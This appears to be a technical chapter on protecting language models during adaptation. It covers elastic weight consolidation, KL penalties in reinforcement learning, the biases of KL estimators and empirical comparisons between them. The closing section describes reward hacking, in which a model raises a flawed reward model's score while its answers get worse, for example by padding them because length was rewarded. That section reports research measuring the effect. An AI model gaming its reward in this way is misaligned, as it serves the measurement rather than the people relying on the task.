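### Elastic weight consolidation

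To protect old abilities, a prior should reflect which weights those abilities depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived such a prior by applying Bayes' rule twice, and called the resulting method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Let A be the data for an old task and B the data for a new one. Then

ln p(θ | A, B) = ln p(B | θ) + ln p(θ | A) + constant

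The posterior after the old task, p(θ | A), serves as the prior for the new one. It contains everything the old data imply about the weights. Maximising the sum of the new task's log-likelihood and the log of this prior would therefore give the same result as training on both data sets together, without keeping the old data.

Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has its peak at the old weights and the same curvature there. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measure the curvature with the Fisher information and keep one number, Fi, for each weight:

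loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fi × (θi − θ0i)²

Fi is calculated from the outputs the original network would produce for old inputs. It is the average, over these outputs, of the squared slope of each output's log-probability with respect to weight i. Fi is large when a small change in the weight noticeably alters the network's predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term to a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more.

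Taken literally, the derivation also determines λ. If the new-task loss and the Fisher information are both averages over examples, λ should equal the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. In practice, researchers choose λ by trying different values, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did for their game-playing experiments.

Their first test used handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network lost the first task soon after switching to the second. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in a row and kept them. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added rotated digits and confirmed that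 networks trained with EWC forget far less than those with plain training, but learn new tasks slightly less efficiently.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They scored human-level play on each game as 1 point, for a maximum total of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1, whereas the EWC agent learned several games. The EWC agent also had a component for recognising the current game and a few weights specific to each game. Information about the current task seems to matter for EWC, since *Fishers for Free?* (2025) restricts its EWC tests to settings where the task's identity is available to the network, citing poor results in other settings.

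### How the weight penalty approximates KL divergence

Although EWC penalises changes in weights, its penalty is an estimate of how much the outputs change. Let d be the change in the weights, and expand KL(p0 || p) in powers of d. The divergence is zero at d = 0 and cannot be negative, so the term proportional to d vanishes and the first remaining term is quadratic. Its coefficients are the average second derivatives of −ln p(y). Because probabilities always sum to one, these equal the average products of first derivatives, which make up the Fisher matrix F. For a small change,

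KL ≈ ½ × Σi Σj di × Fij × dj

or half of d times F times d. Rostami and colleagues give the same expression for the reverse KL, because the two directions differ only in higher-order terms.

Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and chooses between two answers, giving the first a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, where the two answers are equally likely. If θ moves from 0 to 0.2, the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 nats, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

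EWC with weight λ is therefore roughly a KL penalty with weight λ, averaged over the inputs used to compute F. The main limitation of KL penalties in speech adaptation is that they compare the two models only on the new audio. EWC addresses this by using the old inputs once, before training starts, to compute F. It then protects behaviour on those inputs while storing only two numbers per weight.

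A prior over functions directly specifies which outputs are plausible at chosen inputs, without going through the weights. Pan and colleagues argued that exact weight values do not matter, and derived their output penalty from a prior of this kind, applied at a small set of stored examples. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning can similarly be interpreted as a prior over the model's answers.

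### What the approximation loses

The full Fisher matrix for a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal and ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with Fisher information f. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is f. Raising both by 1 produces a true divergence of 2f, but the diagonal penalty is still f. With 100 such weights moving together, the diagonal penalty underestimates the divergence by a factor of 100.

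Fuller Laplace approximations keep some of the interactions between weights. Kronecker-factored versions store a compressed matrix for each layer and performed substantially better than diagonal methods on long sequences of tasks. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that in diffusion models, a type of generative model, a matrix with a single dominant direction works better than the diagonal and adds no overhead.

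Even the full matrix describes only the curvature at the starting point. Suppose the two-answer network above starts at θ = 4, where it gives the first answer a probability of 98.2 percent and the Fisher information is only 0.018. If training moves θ back to 0, making the answers equally likely, the quadratic formula estimates a divergence of 0.14 nats, but the true forward KL is 0.60. Where the original model is confident, the penalty can greatly underestimate the damage from a large move. It can also overestimate the damage, as in the opposite move from 0 to 4, where the estimate is 2.0 nats and the true forward KL is 1.33.

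Researchers also calculate the diagonal in different ways, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not specify theirs. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five versions. The definition requires an average over the outputs that the original model would produce, but many programs use only the correct labels. Popular software libraries add up the slopes over a batch of examples before squaring them, so positive and negative slopes can cancel.

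The test divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks with two classes each. Final accuracy was 69.5 percent without EWC, 84.9 percent with the exact calculation, 83.3 percent with correct labels only and 83.4 percent with batches. EWC clearly helped, but the differences between its versions are less clear because each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Limiting the exact calculation to 500 old examples gave 84.6 percent and cut total training time from 972 to 668 seconds. On an easier digit task, the best λ differed between versions by orders of magnitude, so a value copied from another paper could be badly wrong.

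*Fishers for Free?* avoids calculating the Fisher information separately by using the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep. This substitution gave slightly better results in all three of the paper's EWC tests.

A more basic difficulty with language models is that most people who adapt them lack access to the original training data. They must compute F from substitute data, so it covers old abilities only as well as that data represents them.

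### Penalties over several tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, if necessary with two separate penalties. Ferenc Huszár objected in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) that this approach counts the first task's data twice.

Suppose that the best value of a weight is 0 for task A and 2 for task B, and that its Fisher information is the same for both. Training on B with A's penalty gives a value of 1, which already reflects both tasks. If training on a third task then uses a separate penalty for each earlier task, one is centred at 0 and the other at 1. Their sum is smallest at 0.5, so the weight drifts towards task A's value even if the third task does not use it. Huszár's remedy is a single penalty centred on the latest weights. If its strength is the sum of the two Fisher values, the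 weight in this example stays at 1.

In a published reply, the EWC team defended the original penalty as empirically valid. Huszár had acknowledged that a larger λ for later tasks could partly offset the bias. Later work has tended to use the single penalty, and van de Ven uses it throughout. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) keeps one running total of Fisher information for a language model, so storage does not grow with the number of tasks. Because Fisher values can differ greatly in size between tasks, it rescales each task's values to the same mean before adding them. The dispute does not affect models that engineers adapt only once.

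Sprechmann and colleagues objected to the original version of EWC partly because it stores a set of weights and Fisher values for every task. On 20 shuffled-digit tasks, their method, which stores examples in a memory, beat EWC at every memory size they tried except the smallest, 100 examples per task.

### Tests on language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC while training all the weights of a two-billion-parameter model on Lithuanian web text. They computed the Fisher information from MMLU, a set of test questions on 57 subjects, and tried penalty weights from 0 to 10¹². They tested the model on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

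Average accuracy fell considerably without the penalty. With it, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved on five in Lithuanian. Web text contains little mathematics, and the model retained its ability to solve school mathematics problems only with penalty weights above about 10⁶. From around 10⁹, its Lithuanian answers became less fluent, and at 10¹² the model hardly changed. One of the seven benchmarks was MMLU itself, so the English version of that test was not independent. Šliogeris and colleagues also did not compare EWC with other methods, so penalising changes to all parameters equally or lowering the learning rate might have achieved much of the same benefit.

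Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, did include an equal penalty. They placed a Laplace prior on the small LoRA correction alone while training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. They used three sets of questions on common sense and science to measure what the model retained, and needed only a single batch from each set to compute the Fisher information. For each penalty they report two strengths, one that favours retention and one that favours the new task.

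| Method | Retention: older benchmarks | New task: mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Equal penalty, favouring new task | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Equal penalty, favouring retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty, favouring new task | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty, favouring retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, from Sliwa and colleagues.*

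When the settings favour the new task, the two penalties perform about equally. The Fisher-weighted penalty leads by half a point in mathematics, but those scores vary by around two points between runs. When the settings favour retention, the equal penalty lowers the mathematics score by 6.4 points. The Fisher-weighted penalty lowers it by only 0.8 points and recovers most of the ability that the equal penalty does. Knowing which weights matter therefore seems to help mainly when the penalty is strong.

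Sliwa and colleagues computed the Fisher information from the same three benchmarks they used to measure retention, which could make the method look better than it is. But computing it from either of two of those benchmarks alone still reduced forgetting on all three. Kronecker-factored approximations did no better than the diagonal one. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that LoRA's structure may be partly responsible, because it reduces the richer approximation to a much simpler one.

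LoRA also shows clearly that the approximation is local. The correction is the product of two matrices, A and B, and B starts at zero. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so the Fisher information for A is zero and the penalty does not constrain A. Once B has moved, changes to A do affect the output, but a penalty based on a Fisher estimate from the start of training still ignores them.

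*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* compares EWC with ten other ways to reduce forgetting. The first round used a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained to translate from Amharic, Arabic and Spanish into English. Plain fine-tuning lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 6.3 to 8.1 points, while EWC limited the drop to at most 2.5 points. For almost every setting of another method, some EWC setting scored higher on both translation and the general benchmarks.

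A second round trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. The Fisher information came from 10,000 examples of general instructions and answers. This round also tested whether the model still followed instructions about the translation, such as requests for a formal tone, a particular grammatical gender or a shorter text.

| Method | Translation quality | General benchmarks | Instructions about translation |
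|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |

*Average scores after training on Spanish and English, from *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. The translation score is COMET, an automatic measure of quality.*

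EWC kept nearly all of the model's general ability without reducing translation quality, while the KL penalty, computed on the translation data, kept little of it. But EWC did almost nothing to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions about translation. When asked for a formal Spanish translation, for example, an EWC-trained model used the informal "contigo" where the original had used "con usted".

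The choice of data for the Fisher information does not seem to explain the low score on instructions about tone and gender. General instructions might not reveal which weights control these attributes, but recomputing the Fisher information from examples of the tone and gender instructions left their score at 34.8 and lowered the general average to 58.1. Important weights were also distributed across the layers in much the same way for both kinds of data.

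*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* instead proposes that translation training barely affects the weights behind general ability but constantly pushes on those that control translation style. A fixed quadratic penalty would then be too weak to hold the style weights near their original values. The paper did not measure how far individual weights moved, so this remains a hypothesis. Selective projection decay, which kept much more of this ability, also pulls weights towards their original values. However, the blocks of weights it pulls are chosen at each step, based on whether the current update seems to be heading towards a higher loss.

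## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's own high-scoring answers more likely. Taken to its limit, this would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even a perfect reward would not prevent this. A language model that can produce only one text is undesirable, however good the text, so engineers commonly add a penalty on the reverse KL divergence from the original model.

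### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y. Training maximises

objective = Σ p(y) × r(y) − β × Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / p0(y) )

This is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence. If p can take any values that sum to one, the best p follows exactly. Start by taking out a factor of −β:

objective = −β × Σ p(y) × [ ln( p(y) / p0(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

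Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket becomes a single logarithm:

objective = −β × Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / ( p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The products p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it into the objective gives

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(p || p*)

Z depends only on the original model, the rewards and β, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. RL with a KL penalty therefore moves the model towards a fixed target, which is the original distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled.

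### The original model as a prior over answers

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The original model p0 is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence supplied by the reward, and p* is the posterior.

Suppose the original model gives a rude reply 80 percent of the time and a polite one 20 percent. A classifier assigns the rude reply a 25 percent chance of being inoffensive and the polite reply a 100 percent chance, and the reward is the logarithm of that chance. With β = 1, the optimal model weights each reply by its original probability times its chance of being inoffensive. The weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it gives each reply half the time. This is the original model's distribution conditional on the reply being inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the formula squares each chance, as if two independent judges had both found the reply inoffensive,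 and the rude reply falls to 20 percent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies this interpretation to alignment research, notes that a large β makes the update modest.

This prior is over answers, unlike the priors over weights in MAP adaptation, and the model is trained to reproduce the whole posterior distribution, p*. The prior's influence does not fade as data accumulate, because the RL objective averages over prompts instead of summing over them. Training on more prompts leaves p* unchanged for every prompt, and only β sets the balance between prior and reward.

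The Bayesian reading also distinguishes choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. A flawed reward leads to a bad target because it supplies false evidence. The Bayesian reading suggests other ways to reach the same target, too. In the example with β = 1, an engineer could leave the weights unchanged, sample replies from the original model and keep each with a probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the equivalence proof and uses it to simulate RL for black-box agents.

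Korbak and colleagues also question whether RL is the right framework for language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term degrades a model, while some non-RL methods that minimise a divergence from a target work well. This supports treating the target as the important choice, although the two descriptions of the penalised objective are mathematically equivalent. They concede that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it is little help in choosing β.

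O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, criticise the broader practice of treating RL as inference. An agent has to consider how its actions affect what it will later observe, and they argue that a popular version of the framework handles this poorly. The criticism is weaker when a reward function scores a single finished answer. Even then, p* specifies only the target distribution, not how to reach it, and training cannot reward an answer until the model happens to produce it.

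### Does the objective build in a loss of diversity?

Models trained with RL often give less varied answers than they did before. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself asks for this. Z cancels when one answer's optimal probability is divided by another's, which leaves

p*(a) / p*(b) = p0(a) / p0(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

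If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model. For example, a mathematics problem might have two correct answers, such as two valid proofs. The original model gives one a probability of 0.09, the other 0.01, and wrong answers the remaining 0.90. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0.

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
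|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 76.8 |
| 0.5 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 54.9 |
| 0.2 | 84.9 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.04 |

*Optimal probabilities in percent for the worked example.*

The common correct answer is 9 times as likely as the rare one in every row. Lowering β moves probability away from wrong answers but never favours the rare correct answer over the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about this, but "collapse" is a strong word. The rare answer becomes ten times as likely, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts rises from about 10 percent to 65 percent. The objective preserves an imbalance that the original model already had. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, and the original model does not meet that standard either.

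Their argument is stronger when rewards differ. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a value in common use, the optimal policy makes the better one about 10⁴³ times more likely. A reward model that scores essays or conversation rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so at such a β the target is in effect a single answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the model cannot collapse, because every answer the original model could produce keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would almost never be sampled in practice.

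GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the case of equal rewards. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number received a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to output.

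This is more collapse than the formula predicts. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their original ratio, so no run could favour the less likely number. Some of the loss must therefore come from the training process rather than from the optimum itself.

The worked example shows one way this can happen. Each of the three outcomes (common correct, rare correct, wrong) has one adjustable score, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward with no penalty. The gradient for each score is proportional to that outcome's current probability, so the common correct answer gains faster than the rare one. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 7 percent, the common answer has reached 92 percent and the rare one is still at 1 percent, a ratio of 90 to 1. A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio to 9 to 1. But when the ratio is 90 to 1, a penalty with β = 0.001 affects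 it less than 1 percent as strongly as the reward gradient does.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward itself causes collapse. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning to do so. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the advantage of answers that are already common.

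Other researchers blame the direction of the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that RL implicitly minimises a reverse KL divergence to its target, which lets the model concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" and links it to a familiar pattern in which accuracy on a single attempt rises while the chance of success within many attempts falls.

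GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reverse KL has this effect mainly on models too simple to match the target. A single bell curve fitted by reverse KL to a distribution with two peaks will cover only one of them, but a flexible model can reproduce both under either direction of KL. This argument holds for the optimum but not necessarily for a run that stops early, and their own experiment with 1 and 2 suggests that the path taken during training matters.

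Their remedy is to change the rewards. Among answers above a quality threshold, they pick the one the original model finds likeliest and give every other good answer a bonus:

new reward = reward of the likeliest good answer + β × ( ln p0(likeliest good answer) − ln p0(y) )

In the worked example, the rare answer's bonus is β × ln 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1, and the optimum gives the two correct answers equal probability. Many runs on the task with 1 and 2 came close to an even split. The gains were smaller on creative questions put to a small Qwen model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with forward KL, against 3.88 and 3.96 for two standard methods. The standard errors were around 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve. The bonus is also designed to cancel the prior among high-scoring answers, which is desirable only if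 the scores are trustworthy.

*SAGE* (2026) reshapes the distribution towards which the reverse KL penalty pulls the model. It reports better results in mathematics with both single and repeated attempts.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ answers of just ten tokens. Fortunately, an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum:

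KL(p || p0) = average over answers from p of Σt ln( p(yt | earlier tokens) / p0(yt | earlier tokens) )

Training software samples answers from the adapted model, looks up each token's probability under both models and adds up an estimate for each token. Write w = p0(y) / p(y) for a sampled token. Three estimators are common:

k1 = −ln w

k2 = (ln w)² / 2

k3 = w − 1 − ln w

k1 comes straight from the definition. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that such estimates vary a great deal and can come out negative, although the true divergence never does. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains k2 as a slightly biased estimate that varies less, and shows how to remove the bias while keeping the variance low. That correction produces k3, which adds w − 1 to k1. The average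 of w over samples from p is 1, so the addition changes nothing on average, and k3 is never negative.

The earlier two-answer example, with an original model at (0.5, 0.5) and an adapted one at (0.99, 0.01), shows how they behave.

| Sampled answer | Frequency | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.01 | −3.91 | 7.65 | 45.09 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

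*Estimates of a reverse KL divergence of 0.64 nats.*

k1 and k3 both average to the right value, and k2 gives about half of it. k3 varies much less than k1 when the two models are close, but here a rare sample sends it to 45.

### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest. A programmer can subtract an estimator of the penalty from the reward, which treats it as a fixed number attached to the sampled answer. The usual RL update then makes heavily penalised answers less likely. The programmer can instead add the estimator to the loss, so that the software differentiates the estimator itself.

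Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating an unbiased estimate generally gives a biased gradient. A change in the weights alters the penalty on each sampled answer, and it also alters how often the model produces that answer. Writing ∇ for the gradient and k for any unbiased estimator, the full expression is

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k × ∇ln p(y)

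Differentiating the loss captures only the average of ∇k. For k1, ∇k equals ∇ln p(y), and its average is

Σ p(y) × ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because probabilities always sum to one. k1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty whatever. With k3, ∇k equals (1 − w) × ∇ln p(y). The 1 again averages to zero, and since p(y) × w is p0(y), the remainder is

−Σ p0(y) × ∇ln p(y) = ∇KL(p0 || p)

This is the gradient of forward KL, KL(p0 || p), which Tang and Munos call "reverse", against the more common convention. k2 is a poor estimate of the KL value, but differentiating it gives exactly the gradient of reverse KL, KL(p || p0).

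k1 is correct when used in the reward because the gradient term it omits averages to zero. Using k3 there gives a badly wrong gradient, which on average is the gradient of reverse KL minus forward KL. In the two-answer example, that difference is 0.64 − 1.61 = −0.97, and it falls to about −3.2 if the second answer's probability drops to 0.0001. The penalty then pushes the model further from the original.

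| Estimator | Effect in the loss | Effect in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | No penalty, only noise | Reverse KL |
| k2 | Reverse KL | Neither KL |
| k3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

*What each choice minimises on average, for a single token sampled from the current model.*

In a whole answer, an early token affects which tokens follow, and so how far the models diverge later. The full gradient therefore weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, whereas a loss computed token by token uses only the token's own log-ratio. Tang and Munos describe the result as a partial gradient at best. A k3 loss does not give even a partial gradient. It minimises forward KL at each position, though averaged over answers written by the adapted model.

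GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. It includes k3 in its loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that k3 was chosen on principles for estimating the value of the KL divergence, without considering its role as a loss.

### What the errors cost in practice

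When the adapted model stays close to the original, the two directions of KL nearly coincide, so the mistake of using k3 in the loss should do little harm. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL. The methods differed when they trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it was initially far from. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, k3 reduced it only slightly, and the gradient for whole answers reduced it fastest.

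Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen and Llama models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1. Putting the k1 estimator in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting the k3 estimator in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it averaged 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences.

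They conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. But the comparison uses the same β for both methods, and forward KL can constrain the model much more strongly than reverse KL at the same β. Both methods did better with smaller β, so part of the gap could come from k3 acting as a stronger penalty.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) made a similar comparison on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably. k3 was unstable, while k2 stayed smooth. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) takes the value of the estimate from k3 and its gradient from k2.

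Samples from an older copy of the model create a further bias. Large training runs often generate answers in bulk and then make several updates, so the model has changed by the time it learns from them. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 computed on tokens from the wrong source estimates neither direction of KL.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open model trained with GRPO, corrects for this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when sampled. The ratio compensates for the stale samples, and differentiating it also supplies the missing part of the gradient. Even when the ratio equals 1, its gradient is ∇ln p(y), the factor that the loss otherwise leaves out. The paper reports that uncorrected k3 gives huge weights to tokens that are much more likely under the original model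 than under the current one, and that the resulting noise accumulates and destabilises training. In the two-answer example, a sample of the second answer gets a weight of 49 from k3 and 3.9 from k2. The paper does not separately measure how much the correction helped, and it adds that mathematics sometimes benefited from a weak penalty or none.

A biased KL penalty can still be better than none when samples are stale. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles with a deliberately long delay between sampling and learning. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though both are biased in that setting.

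In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) disagree with the advice to penalise whole answers. In a long chain of reasoning, the whole-answer gradient makes the update to an early token depend on the divergence of thousands of later ones. They report that this gradient did not help in reasoning or tool-use tasks, and recommend a token-level penalty in the loss. Shah and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, so each recommendation could be right for the answer lengths on which it was tested.

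Zhang and Ba's method computes the KL exactly over the most likely tokens and estimates the rest by sampling. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 53.9 percent on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8 percent under GRPO. The method also replaces the frozen original model with a running average of the adapted model's recent weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimator. A moving reference limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can drift from the original over a long run.

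### Penalising forward KL

Forward KL averages over the original model's answers, so the samples must come from that model. This simplifies the gradient because the original model is frozen, so training does not affect which answers are sampled. The gradient is −∇ln p(y) averaged over those answers, where p(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y. Minimising forward KL is therefore ordinary supervised training on text generated by the original model, which is a form of replay.

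Samples from the adapted model can replace these answers if each one is weighted by w, but this fails where protection matters most. If the adapted model's probability for the second answer in the two-answer example has fallen to 0.0001, that answer appears about once in 10,000 samples, with a weight of 5,000, whereas it would appear in about half the samples from the original model. Until it appears, nothing in the training samples shows that it is missing.

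The optimum also changes. With a forward KL penalty it is

p(y) = β × p0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. Differences in reward have a much milder effect than under reverse KL. For two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, with β = 0.001, the better one becomes about 200 times likelier, compared with 10⁴³ times. That is still lopsided, and GX-Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that a forward KL penalty will keep all good answers in play.

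Forward KL also preserves the original model's mistakes. In the example with 90 percent wrong answers, the optimum at β = 0.1 leaves 8.9 percent of the probability on them, compared with 0.04 percent under reverse KL.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to protect the original model's capabilities without also preserving its mistakes. It splits forward KL into three parts, which measure changes in the total share of correct answers, the proportions among correct answers, and the proportions among wrong ones. The penalty keeps only the second part. Before training, the original model writes several answers to each of a set of prompts, and a checker discards the wrong ones. The remaining answers are stored and used throughout training. In the worked example, this penalty would hold the two correct answers at 9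 to 1 and let RL remove every wrong answer.

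## Protection against exploiting a flawed reward

Engineers originally used the KL penalty in language-model RL more because they could not fully trust the reward than to prevent forgetting. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, usually written by the original model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its scores are then used as the reward in training. Those scores are reliable only for answers like the ones people compared. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the adapted model where the reward model's errors are small.

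Without such a limit, training can keep raising the measured reward while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model exploits a particular flaw. Engineers could instead collect new human comparisons as the model changes, but these are expensive.

### A gold reward in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation without paying for human judgements at every step. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a GPT-3 model to raise the proxy score and tracked the gold score. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and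 keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Let d be the square root of the reverse KL divergence from the original model. The curves that fitted the gold reward were

RL: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are fitted constants (β is not the penalty weight here) and the original model scores zero. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is 2.72 times as far. Since KL is the square of d, the formula implies that a model at 7.4 times the peak's KL is no better than the original. For best-of-n, the factor is 4.

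Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline after the peak to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

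They ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the runs reached a higher proxy score at a given KL but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, which they called "akin to early stopping". They warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their RL algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model, which slowed the drift from the original even without the penalty.

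Early stopping is still useful. Outside an experiment, though, engineers can't observe the gold reward, so they have to guess the right penalty weight, much as they would have to guess when to stop.

### Later tests of the penalty

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered a two-billion-parameter model's proxy reward but improved its answers, as rated by a separate judge. This fits the 2022 result, since a run held near the peak gives better answers than one that has gone far past it.

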